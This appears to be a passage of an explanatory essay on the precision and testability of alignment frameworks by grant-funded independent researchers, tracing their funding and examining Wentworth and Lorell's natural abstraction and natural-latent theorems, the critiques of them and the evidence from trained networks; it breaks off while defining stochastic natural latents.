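# How precise and testable are the alignment frameworks of grant-funded independent researchers?

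## What are these frameworks, and what would make one precise or testable?

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems, including ones more capable than their overseers, to pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Most of this research is done at AI companies, universities and institutes. A small part comes from independent researchers, which here means people who live on a personal or small-team grant and have no such employer. Since about 2018, several of them have built frameworks, which are linked sets of concepts and claims meant to explain how AI systems think or how to align them. Some contain long proofs, while others consist mostly of analogies, arguments and examples.

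Few people work on these frameworks. The consultancy Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has separate entries for three of the frameworks below, and estimates that one to ten people work on the first, three on the second, and one to five on the third. By comparison, it guesses that more than 500 full-time staff work on the routine adjustment of models after training.

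### Living on a grant, writing for a forum

John Wentworth's path into grant-funded independent alignment research is fairly typical. According to his *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried various things for a year and got his first grant in late 2019. He expected to earn about $90,000 in 2021. Each grant application took about a day to write, and he usually got an answer within a month or so.

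He recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund with roots in the effective altruism movement. It makes many small grants to individuals. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained that it sets pay by taking 30% off what the person would earn in industry, bearing in mind that self-employed people need perhaps 20–40% more to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

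The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn. A panel of evaluators estimates numerically how much good more money would do at each applicant, and software combines their numbers with Tallinn's own. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations totalling $34.33 million, of which about 86% went to AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). SFF budgeted $10–20 million for the main track alone of its 2026 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Individuals receive this money through a charity, which in Wentworth's case is Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone also runs the website where he publishes.

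These funders are not entirely separate. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. A researcher's three grants may therefore come from only one or two original donors.

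Most of the work discussed here appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion site, on its companion, the Alignment Forum, or on both. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only a smaller group of approved members can post there. The posts often came years before any conference paper and sometimes took the place of one. Wentworth gives two reasons for publishing this way. The first is that the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers have not agreed on its basic concepts or problems. Each researcher therefore has to explain at length why a question is the right one to ask, and journals have little room for that. The second is that a newcomer with no references gets a grant mainly by pointing to posts that show a grasp of the problem.

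This probably affects how exact the work is. Wentworth advises newcomers to trace their intuitions and explain them "without having to formalize everything", to put examples before general statements, and to remember that even technical readers skip dense mathematics. In the same essay, Wentworth asks theorists to sketch possible empirical tests. So the format allows precision and testing, but a researcher can build a readership and an income well before supplying much of either.

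### Six frameworks and who paid for them

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth has been developing it since about 2020, more recently with David Lorell. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists $35,000 for tools to test it, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for Lorell. Of the researchers covered here, Wentworth comes closest to being purely independent.

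Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems (2019–2022, with several co-authors) show that, under certain conditions, agents that choose perfectly tend to keep their options open for most goals. Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University for most of that time, and the Long-Term Future Fund also gave him $30,000 in 2020.

Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory in 2022. It describes values as many learned influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts. Neither researcher was strictly independent. Pope was a doctoral student, and Turner held a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university centre in Berkeley, with a $31,500 supplement from the same fund. The fund later approved $220,000 for another year but had not yet paid it out when it published its 2023 report. By 2025 Arb Research listed Turner among Google DeepMind's safety staff.

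Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning and choice that uses sets of probability distributions where standard theory uses a single one. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report lists a $100,000 grant for Kosoy's wider programme. A later grant of the same size covered half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment non-profit, paid the other half. Arb Research now also lists British government bodies among the funders, so Kosoy's position now looks more like that of a small group leader.

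In his work on brain-like AGI, Steven Byrnes studies how the brain's built-in drives produce human motives, and whether designers of a future AI with a similar architecture could use the answer. He began this work as a hobby alongside a full-time job and is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. Astera is the only funder Arb Research lists for the work.

Belief-state geometry (since 2024) is the work of Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues. They hold that a network trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence represents, in its internal activity, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of whatever produces the sequence. Of the six frameworks, this one fits the label "independent" least well, since Shai and Riechers came from academic science and now work through their own organisation, Simplex. Arb Research lists academic groups, Astera and Coefficient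 Giving as funders of the wider line of research.

### Two scales

Adam Gleave, then a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, complained in its May 2021 report that "slippery and imprecise language" was common in AI safety and led to confusion. He doubted that anyone would find a formal definition of goal-directedness that everybody accepted, but thought attempts were worth funding because they reveal hidden assumptions. People often confuse this complaint about precision with the complaint that a framework makes no predictions, but the two need separate scales.

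Formalization, the first of them, means stating a claim exactly enough that someone could prove or refute it. The steps go roughly like this:

- An image. "Values are like a committee." Two readers can picture quite different things and have no way of finding out.
- A definition. Given any particular system, two readers who apply it correctly must agree on whether the system qualifies.
- A proof sketch, which outlines why a theorem about the defined objects should hold but leaves some steps or conditions unstated. The missing condition is sometimes the one that fails.
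- A full proof, with every step on the page for a patient reader to check.
- A machine-checked proof, in which software such as Lean verifies each step. Lean cannot tell whether the definitions capture what the author had in mind.

A claim is testable to the degree that it rules out observations someone could actually make. The least testable claims are compatible with anything a system might do. Loose predictions, such as "agents will generalize differently in different contexts", are more testable because some results would count against them, but they still leave a lot of room for argument after the test. The most testable claims are numerical predictions written down before the test.

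A framework can be high in precision and low in testability, or the reverse. For example, a network that behaves differently from what a theorem about optimal agents describes doesn't refute the theorem, because no network trained on a complicated task is optimal. To get a prediction from the theorem, someone has to add a claim about how closely trained networks resemble optimal agents, and that claim can be false even if the proof is correct. Readers do miss this. Habryka, whose fund had paid for some of the power-seeking work, wrote in the 2023 report that he deeply regretted the work's academic and formal presentation because people kept reading the results as stronger than they were. He added that Turner seemed to regret it too.

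The opposite case, testable predictions with almost no theory behind them, is easier to find outside AI. Centuries before Newton explained the tides, harbour towns had tables that predicted high water from the number of days since the new moon. Anyone standing on the quay could see when a table was wrong.

### One sentence, rewritten twice

Consider the sentence "a trained agent has several values that compete". As it stands it is an image. Here is one way to turn it into a definition. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent has several competing values if

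$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(s)\,u_i(s,a)\Big), \qquad n \ge 2,$$

where each $u_i$ is a value that scores the available actions, each $g_i(s) \ge 0$ is the strength with which the situation activates that value, and in at least one situation two active values give their top score to different actions.

This is progress on the first scale but not on the second, because every agent that gives each of its actions a nonzero probability satisfies it. For any such agent and any action $b$, let $u_2$ give a large bonus $M$ to $b$ and zero to everything else, let $u_1$ be $\log \pi$ with the same bonus subtracted from $b$, and set both activations to 1. The bonuses cancel, so the sum is $\log \pi$ and the formula returns the agent's original behaviour. Yet $u_2$ favours $b$ and, for large enough $M$, $u_1$ favours something else. Even an agent that wants only one thing therefore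 counts as having "several competing values".

The framework does not specify in advance which values the agent has or what activates them. Suppose a simulated robot learns to collect a coin in training rooms where the coin always lies by the north wall. A specific hypothesis would be that the robot has learned two values, "reach the coin" and "go north", and that the coin's influence weakens steadily with distance. If the coin is then placed $d$ steps to the south, the log-odds that the robot heads for the coin rather than the north wall should, under the formula above, fall linearly with distance, as $\alpha - \beta d$.

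Suppose the robot heads for the coin 95% of the time at 2 steps and 50% of the time at 10. Those two measurements fix $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the model then predicts 81% at 6 steps, before that distance is tested. With 400 runs at each distance, chance could put the measured rate about five points above or below the prediction, so a result of 95% or 50% would contradict it. A robot that pursued only the coin and could always see it would stay near 100% at every distance.

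A robot that values only the coin but loses sight of it at a distance would also produce a falling curve, so the experimenter has to record where the robot goes when it doesn't head for the coin. A robot with a second value would go north, while one that has lost sight of the coin could go anywhere. Stephanie Palmer, a theoretical physicist who works on the brain, ran into the same difficulty and described it in The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, a written debate among four researchers. Palmer's team had found that cells in the retina carry close to the theoretical maximum of information about what comes next. Reviewers were hostile. The team then tested a standard textbook model of the same cells on the same stimuli, and the model fell short of the maximum. After that the result was much easier to publish, because it was now evidence against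 a specific rival.

Suppose the robot's figure at 6 steps comes out at 60%. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it forbids some possible observation. By that standard the straight-line model is scientific, and this result refutes it. But a defender of competing values can keep the general idea and replace the straight line with another curve. Imre Lakatos replied to Popper that scientists constantly protect a core idea by adjusting the assumptions around it, and are often right to, so one failed test seldom settles much. Lakatos instead judged the whole research programme over time. It is progressive if the adjustments keep yielding new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate facts that other people have found. In a 1973 broadcast that The Transmitter quotes, he asked for "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions", and thought a few would be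 enough.

That standard is more forgiving than Popper's in the early years of an idea and arguably harsher later. Cian O'Donnell, another of the four debaters, was more lenient than either philosopher. In O'Donnell's view, theories built on abstract entities like attention are not falsifiable, but they are useful when they help someone think of the next experiment, as long as nobody takes them too seriously. By the end of the week, the group had opted to call such ideas "frameworks" instead of theories.

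## What has the natural abstraction work defined, proved and tested?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of minds converge on the same concepts. The hypothesis also includes an account of what those concepts are, in terms of information. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away" from it.

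Nearly all of the mathematics is about information, but its use for alignment depends on the claim about minds. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) restates that he wants a theory of abstraction good enough to let people read an AI's internal concepts, pick a suitable target among them and point the AI's own planning at it. If the AI's concepts have nothing in common with human ones, no such target exists.

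### What survives at a distance

The standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with a slight error soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box stay the same, and after a short time those numbers contain all the information that helps with prediction. Wentworth stresses that this is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, because it follows from how the gas moves and not from how the observer thinks.

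The Telephone Theorem, which Wentworth sketched in 2021, extends the idea to anything that passes along a chain. Let $X_0 \to X_1 \to X_2 \to \dots$ be a Markov chain, meaning that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, as in the children's game where each player hears only the previous player's whisper. The mutual information $I(X_0;X_t)$ is the number of bits that $X_t$ reveals about the start. It can never rise from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Once it has, each step passes on practically everything relevant that it received. It follows that there are summaries $f_t$ with

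$$P(X_0\mid X_t)=P(X_0\mid f_t(X_t)),\qquad f_t(X_t)-f_{t+1}(X_{t+1})\to 0 \text{ in probability.}$$

The summary contains everything that $X_t$ reveals about the start, and in the long run it stops changing.

Suppose the whispered message is two bits long, and each player repeats the first bit perfectly but flips the second bit one time in ten. After 20 players, the second bit carries only about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the original, while the first is intact, so the first bit is the abstraction. But after five players the second bit still carries about 0.08 bits, and a theorem about the limit doesn't settle whether that is enough to count as part of the abstraction.

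The summary also depends on which chain someone draws through the world. Wentworth therefore looked for a definition that needed no chain. He considered picking a variable at random from a collection, redrawing it given the values of all the others, and repeating this many times. Any information about the original values that remains must have been present in more than one place. For example, the speed of a rotating gear survives because anyone can estimate it from any small patch of the gear, but the velocity of one atom does not.

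Even when the summary is short, the distribution of the details it leaves out may be too complex to calculate with in practice. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result from statistics, limits this problem for repeated independent measurements. If a summary of fixed size captures everything the data reveal about an unknown parameter, however many measurements are taken, then under some regularity conditions the distribution of the measurements belongs to the exponential family. This family includes the bell curve and the coin flip, and is comparatively easy to work with.

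Wentworth generalized this to variables that do influence one another, provided each interacts directly with only a few neighbours. Suppose $n$ variables $X$ depend on a parameter $\Theta$, and a summary $G(X)$ of only $D \ll n$ numbers captures everything $X$ reveals about $\Theta$. Then

$$P(X\mid\Theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\Theta)}\;e^{\,U(\Theta)^{\top}\sum_{i\notin E} g_i(X_{N_i})}\;h(X)\prod_{i\in E}\psi_i(X_{N_i}\mid\Theta).$$

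Here $N_i$ is the small group of variables that interact in the $i$-th factor, $Z$ is a normalizing constant, and $E$ is a small set of exceptions whose factors $\psi_i$ may take any form. Most of the system then behaves like an exponential family.

Wentworth hoped to apply the generalized theorem to the information that survives resampling, and in 2022 he mentioned a proof that he could. The proof was wrong, so the theorem's connection to abstraction remained a conjecture, and he later put the chance that it is false at 80%. The theorem itself still holds.

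### Two conditions and two theorems

From 2023 Wentworth and Lorell worked mainly on natural latents. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the cleanest version. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$ (such as two patches of a photograph or the same gas at two times), if it satisfies two conditions.

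Mediation means that for someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither observation gives any further information about the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Redundancy means that either observation is enough, by itself, to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be strings of eight bits. Three fair coin flips set the first three bits, which are the same in both strings, and separate flips set the other five bits of each. Let $\Lambda$ be the three shared bits. Redundancy holds exactly, because either string's first three bits give $\Lambda$. Mediation holds because, given any value of $\Lambda$, such as 101, the other five bits of each string have 32 equally likely values and each pair of values has probability $1/1024 = 1/32 \times 1/32$, as independence requires. Without conditioning on $\Lambda$, the strings are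 far from independent, because two strings with different first three bits never occur together.

A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other. The first two bits alone are redundant, but they don't mediate, because the strings also share the third bit. The whole of $X_1$ mediates trivially, but it isn't redundant, because $X_2$ contains no information about five of its bits.

Theorem 1 connects the two conditions. If $\Lambda$ mediates between the observations, and each observation alone determines some other latent $\Lambda'$, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. In the exact case, this follows because the two observations are independent given $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda'$ is a function of $X_1$ and also of $X_2$. Given $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ is therefore independent of itself, so it must be constant. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams that track approximation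 errors, and a reader later rederived it algebraically in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*.

Theorem 2 is about translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, and rests on these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about everything else.
- They split what they observe into the same two parts.
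- Each agent's latent mediates between the parts.

Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" half follows from Theorem 1, since Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, or $X_2$. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of each observation alone, which means it is redundant.

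In the string example, if Alice uses the three shared bits, she can always recover them from Bob's latent, even if his latent includes all of $X_1$. If she uses all eight bits of $X_1$, she may not be able to recover them, because Bob may keep only the shared bits, which don't determine the other five.

This is a complete proof about exactly defined objects, which makes it much more rigorous than most alignment theory posted on forums. It doesn't show that natural latents exist in any particular case, and for many distributions they don't. Alice and Bob are probability distributions with a latent variable attached. Nothing in the proof ties them to a brain or a neural network, so someone still has to check whether a trained system contains anything that satisfies the mediation condition. The 2025 paper's definition of redundancy also rules out natural latents with randomness of their own,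 and an early proof that this restriction loses no generality was flawed.

### Noise and near-agreement

An exact natural latent exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the value of some strict constraint between them, such as "the first three bits match". A little noise destroys such a latent, as *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) shows for a single shared bit. If the second copy always matches the first, two observers who each see one copy can both extract one bit and be certain that they agree. If a random bit replaces the second copy 1% of the time, the copies still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the observers can no longer extract any information that they are certain to agree on.

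The usefulness of the theorems therefore depends on how well they tolerate small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure a failure of redundancy by the entropy $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$, the number of bits of $\Lambda$ that remain unknown once $X_i$ is known. They measure a failure of mediation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, also in bits.

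Their worked example has Carol flipping a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is simply whichever side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same one. They are likely to differ only when the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6%, and the average uncertainty comes to 0.058 bits. The approximate form of Theorem 1 then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within

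$$\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}=0+2\times 0.058\approx 0.12 \text{ bits.}$$

That error is small, but most people would call the bias, not the median, the concept behind the flips, and the bias does worse. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) measures redundancy more leniently than Wentworth and Lorell do, by how much one batch still reveals about the bias to someone who has seen the other. That is about half a bit, however long the batches are. The second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and so gives $\tfrac12\log_2 2$ bits. The exact bias fails Wentworth and Lorell's stricter measure altogether, because no finite number of flips can determine a real number exactly. Rounding the bias coarsely makes it more redundant but leaves some of the correlation between batches unexplained.

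The trade-off is quite general. With redundancy measured in the lenient way, the two redundancy errors of any latent add up to

$$I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda),$$

where the last term is the mediation error. For two measurements that follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the best achievable errors exactly. At a correlation of 0.99 the measurements share about 2.8 bits, and the simplest latent that fully mediates leaves each redundancy error at about half a bit. At a correlation of 0.5 they share only 0.21 bits and each error is 0.29, which is more than there was to share. Tolerating some mediation error helps, but even for almost identical measurements the best compromise leaves errors of about a fifth of a bit. So approximate natural latents are a reasonable model of concepts like temperature, which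 many observers can measure finely, and a poor one where two views of the world barely overlap.

All of these errors concern the latents. The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is much more fragile. Wentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, published the counterexample himself. Let $X_1$ be a million random bits that enter a communication channel and $X_2$ the million bits that come out. Under the distribution $P_0$ the channel works perfectly, so $X_1=X_2$ and the natural latent is the entire message. Under $Q_0$ the channel is broken and the output has nothing to do with the input. The natural latent is then empty, because there is no correlation to explain. Now let each agent hedge very slightly:

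$$P=(1-2^{-50})\,P_0+2^{-50}\,Q_0,\qquad Q=2^{-50}\,P_0+(1-2^{-50})\,Q_0.$$

The KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million bits in the message. Yet the full message is a natural latent under $P$ and the empty latent is natural under $Q$, with errors of only about $2^{-30}$ bits in both cases. So there can be no theorem that agents whose predictions are close in this sense must have close latents.

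Some readers doubted that this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can legitimately change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and that the two agents here hold very different beliefs about the channel. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep two hypotheses, each with its own latent, and weigh them against each other.

Those are fair points about the example, but the limitation matters for the intended use because a superhuman AI would differ from people partly by predicting better. In a comment under the 2025 paper, Wentworth confirmed that the theorems are not always robust when the agents agree only approximately. He added that a variant based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation, partly avoids the problem. A reader replied that the two agents in that variant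 still see the same data.

Two results offer partial repairs. A month after the counterexample, Wentworth added a bound to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* for latents built by resampling, and called it mediocre because it worsens as the number of variables grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays natural as the weights in a mixture of models vary, it is approximately natural for each model.

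### What the reviewers objected to in 2023

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the whole body of work in 2023, before natural latents had their present form. They split the hypothesis into nine subclaims and wrote full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth published sketches of them. They thought the work had made real conceptual progress, but did not accept Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was 80% worked out.

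They objected that the theorems described infinite limits, while useful abstractions live at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes it out long before it could reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed completely, and later in the exchange he admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. Later work has come closer to closing this gap than any other raised in the review. An earlier post with the same main title as the 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, described the handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously", and the 2025 theorems include explicit bounds for errors in mediation and redundancy.

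There has been less progress on the dependence on the choice of variables. The reviewers imagined two particles that are always on the same side of a central point. The particles' positions share information, since either one reveals which side the other particle is on. But if the particles are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them, those two variables may share none. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth answered that physics is local, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. One reviewer doubted this because many local changes of description, applied in sequence, can add up to a change that involves everything at once. The 2025 paper avoids the problem by assuming that the two agents agree on a split.

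Wentworth had written that it was basically proven that the universe has low-dimensional summaries at large distances. The reviewers believed the claim but pointed out that no theorem addressed the number of dimensions. Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited", and that his intuition from physics, that constraints are usually low-dimensional, was perhaps not true in general. For two minds to have the same concept and not just similar ones, the hypothesis also needs minds to choose from a discrete set of abstractions instead of a continuous range. No theorem shows that they do, so both claims remain empirical.

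Another objection, probably the most important for alignment, is that the theorems depend only on the amount of information and not on how a system encodes it. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, Theorem 2 would count Alice's latent as a function of Bob's even if the translation took longer than the age of the universe. People who want to find human concepts inside an AI need a translation they can carry out. Wentworth said he totally agreed and was already working on this, and it is still on his list of open problems.

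Finally, the reviewers worried about the shortage of experiments. The theory had begun as preparation for an empirical test. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon, but in 2023 there still hadn't been a major one. He replied that he runs experiments to find the right answers, not to build an impressive defence, which is part of his broader case against premature rigour.

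One of the three reviewers later regretted not conveying their overall impression more clearly. They and Wentworth turned out to disagree little on most details, but his writing was far more optimistic than they were.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a review soon afterwards, having questioned Wentworth at length. He was harsher about the mathematics and more sympathetic to the aim, which he had once pursued himself. He mainly criticized the theorem about resampling. When he looked for a finite example, he learned that the theorem requires infinitely many variables, and he then constructed a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. Requiring infinitely many variables is a problem for everyday concepts such as "window", his standard example, because there are only finitely many windows.

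Soares also thought that the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem should have explained why the world so often allows a small summary $G$, and how to find one, instead of assuming that $G$ exists. Wentworth accepted that this was a "great big gap" which he had been overlooking. Natural latents answer the complaint about infinity, because their two conditions make sense for just two observations. They do little to answer the complaint about $G$. The conditions specify what a shared summary has to be like, but the argument that ordinary objects have one still relies on intuition and examples.

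Soares seems to have been most annoyed that Wentworth claimed more in English than his theorems proved, so that readers would credit the mathematics with more than it contained. Soares expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. If he is right, Theorems 1 and 2 could both be true while the claim about minds is false.

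### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth's own experiments have been small. An early attempt to calculate abstractions with linear approximations did not work. In the summer of 2022, he ran what he called relatively simple checks on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, to see which information carried over a distance.

Wentworth and Lorell rely mostly on other people's observations as evidence of convergence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have divided the world into candidate meanings before hearing the words. Researchers keep finding human-readable features inside neural networks. People can also join parts of different networks, or merge the networks, and the result often works.

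They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks with different designs, tasks and types of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues gave two networks the same items and checked whether items that one represented as similar were also similar in the other. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. That agreement was slight, at most about 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

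Later results are mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell University translated text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a passage inside a model, from one model's format to another's without any examples of the same passage in both formats. This would be hard if the two models arranged meanings in unrelated ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although the networks still matched in which items were close neighbours.

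Other work counts against the strong version. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on problems from group theory. Even with the same architecture and the same order of training data, the networks learned different representations, in different orders. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, showed that a language model can compartmentalize a concept that appears in its training data in several forms, such as a fact in English and in Swahili or a function in Python and in Haskell. They studied representations within a single model, so their work bears only indirectly on convergence between two. But if one network can fail to unify different forms of the same concept, shared information in the data is evidently not enough to produce a shared representation.

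One reader of the 2023 review thought the whole programme needed more learning theory, since what minds converge on depends on what they can learn from limited data and computation. A recent theorem about LeJEPA, a method for training networks without labels, is an example of the kind of result this could produce. In a broad class of simple worlds, the method provably recovers the world's latent variables, up to a linear change of coordinates, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution. No other distribution gives the same guarantee in that class. Unlike Theorem 2, this theorem describes what a learner will represent, but it holds under much narrower conditions than the natural abstraction hypothesis would need.

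Even if all the measurements agreed, convergence among today's networks would be weak evidence that a system with a different design and training data would learn the same concepts. The networks learn from text that people wrote and pictures that people chose to take, often with captions naming what someone found interesting. A language model's concept of "tree" may reflect a category that exists in nature, or it may reflect the habits of the people who wrote its training text. Many of the models also share a basic architecture and training method.

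Wentworth wrote in 2025 that anyone who tries to apply natural latents directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused", but he and Lorell count convergence among neural networks as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. These positions are compatible. There is still a gap between the evidence and the theory, because studies like that of Huh and colleagues measure whether representations are similar without checking whether the shared part satisfies mediation and redundancy.

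A better test would use data that nobody selected or labelled, such as raw sensor readings from a moving fluid, and networks with very different designs. The experimenters would also have to say in advance what counts as having a concept. The presence of the information isn't enough, because a network that discards nothing contains the information for every possible concept in its input. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a more precise prediction, that a system which has to predict one observation from another through a bottleneck of limited bandwidth should often represent the natural latent at that bottleneck. In the eight-bit example, a network that could pass on only three bits should pass on the shared ones. For a gas, it should pass on something equivalent to the temperature.

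This follows from the definitions when the natural latent is exact and the predictor is perfect, but for trained networks and approximate latents it is a prediction. If networks that predicted equally well regularly carried different quantities through the bottleneck, or encoded the same one so differently that no simple method could translate between them, that would be strong evidence against the claim about minds. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests another possible test. As the correlations between two views weaken with distance, the best shared concept should lose features one at a time rather than blurring them all together. That pattern could show up in learned representations.

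The hypothesis as usually worded is still hard to refute. It says that "most" or "a wide range of" minds converge, and one reader complained that a defender can dismiss any two systems that fail to share a concept as exceptions. In 2023 Wentworth suggested "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures" as the relevant class, which includes brains, trained networks and much else. Until someone specifies the class and how much its members' concepts must overlap, a failed test will count against a particular version of the hypothesis but not the general idea.

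### What the 2025 update lists as missing

In the 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold and says he and Lorell are now looking for the next one. He divides the remaining work into a part that starts from the physical world and a part that starts from minds.

On the physical side, how information is encoded is still an open question. The mathematics can be used to work out a lot about which information has to pass from place to place, but much less about the form it should take. It may also identify the variables that belong in a law without giving the law itself, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but not the equation that relates them. The authors also don't know how to get from a summary back to a realistic sample of the details. To fill in a small region, they would first need a realistic sample of its boundary, which they can't produce either.

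Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical descriptions, from circuit plans to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether that format works for natural abstractions in general. A commenter suggested that the format is common because people cannot keep track of many interacting causes at once, which would make the diagrams evidence about human readers rather than about nature. For example, nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow.

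Other critics of the update thought the examples were too easy. Concepts such as love and humour are closer than temperature to those an alignment target would need, but they may depend on how human minds are built, and an AI with a different architecture might have little use for them. One commenter accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory without first patiently studying many particular concepts.

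Wentworth calls the part that starts from minds "much more wide open". The plan is to train networks of several designs on images or video of physical systems, work out what each represents and how, and look for convergence. He would first like to know how structure in the data gets into a network, ideally without knowing that structure beforehand. He thinks a probable foundation is singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of a network's possible settings. A commenter objected that the theory's basic version describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting. Real training moves step by step from an arbitrary starting point, so what a network learns can depend on the route it took.

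## What happened when outsiders checked a proof about natural latents?

Wentworth and Lorell's two theorems apply only to latents whose value any single observation nearly determines. Many plausible concepts don't qualify, because they contain detail that no observation determines, like the tenth decimal place of a coin's bias. Whether this restriction rules out anything important is an exact mathematical question, and answering it took from April 2025 to August 2026. In that time Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, two readers showed that it failed, and Lorell eventually found a different proof by working with language models.

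### What the conjecture claims

For the two observations $X$ and $Y$, a latent $\Lambda$ has a mediation error of $I(X;Y\mid\Lambda)$. The other condition, redundancy, has a strict and a lenient version.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced deterministic natural latents, which must meet a strict condition that $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid Y)$ are both small. Stochastic natural latents only need small $I(\Lambda;Y\mid X)$ and $I(\Lambda;X\mid Y)$. Under this weaker condition, someone who has seen one observation may still be unsure of $\Lambda$, as long as the other observation wouldn't help.

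When two eight-bit strings share their first three bits, those bits plus the result of an independent coin flip form a perfect stochastic natural latent $\Lambda$. But neither string reveals the flip, so $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is one bit. Dropping the flip fixes this. When the errors are exactly zero, such a fix always exists, because the possible pairs of observations fall into separate blocks, such as all the pairs of strings that begin with 101, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent.

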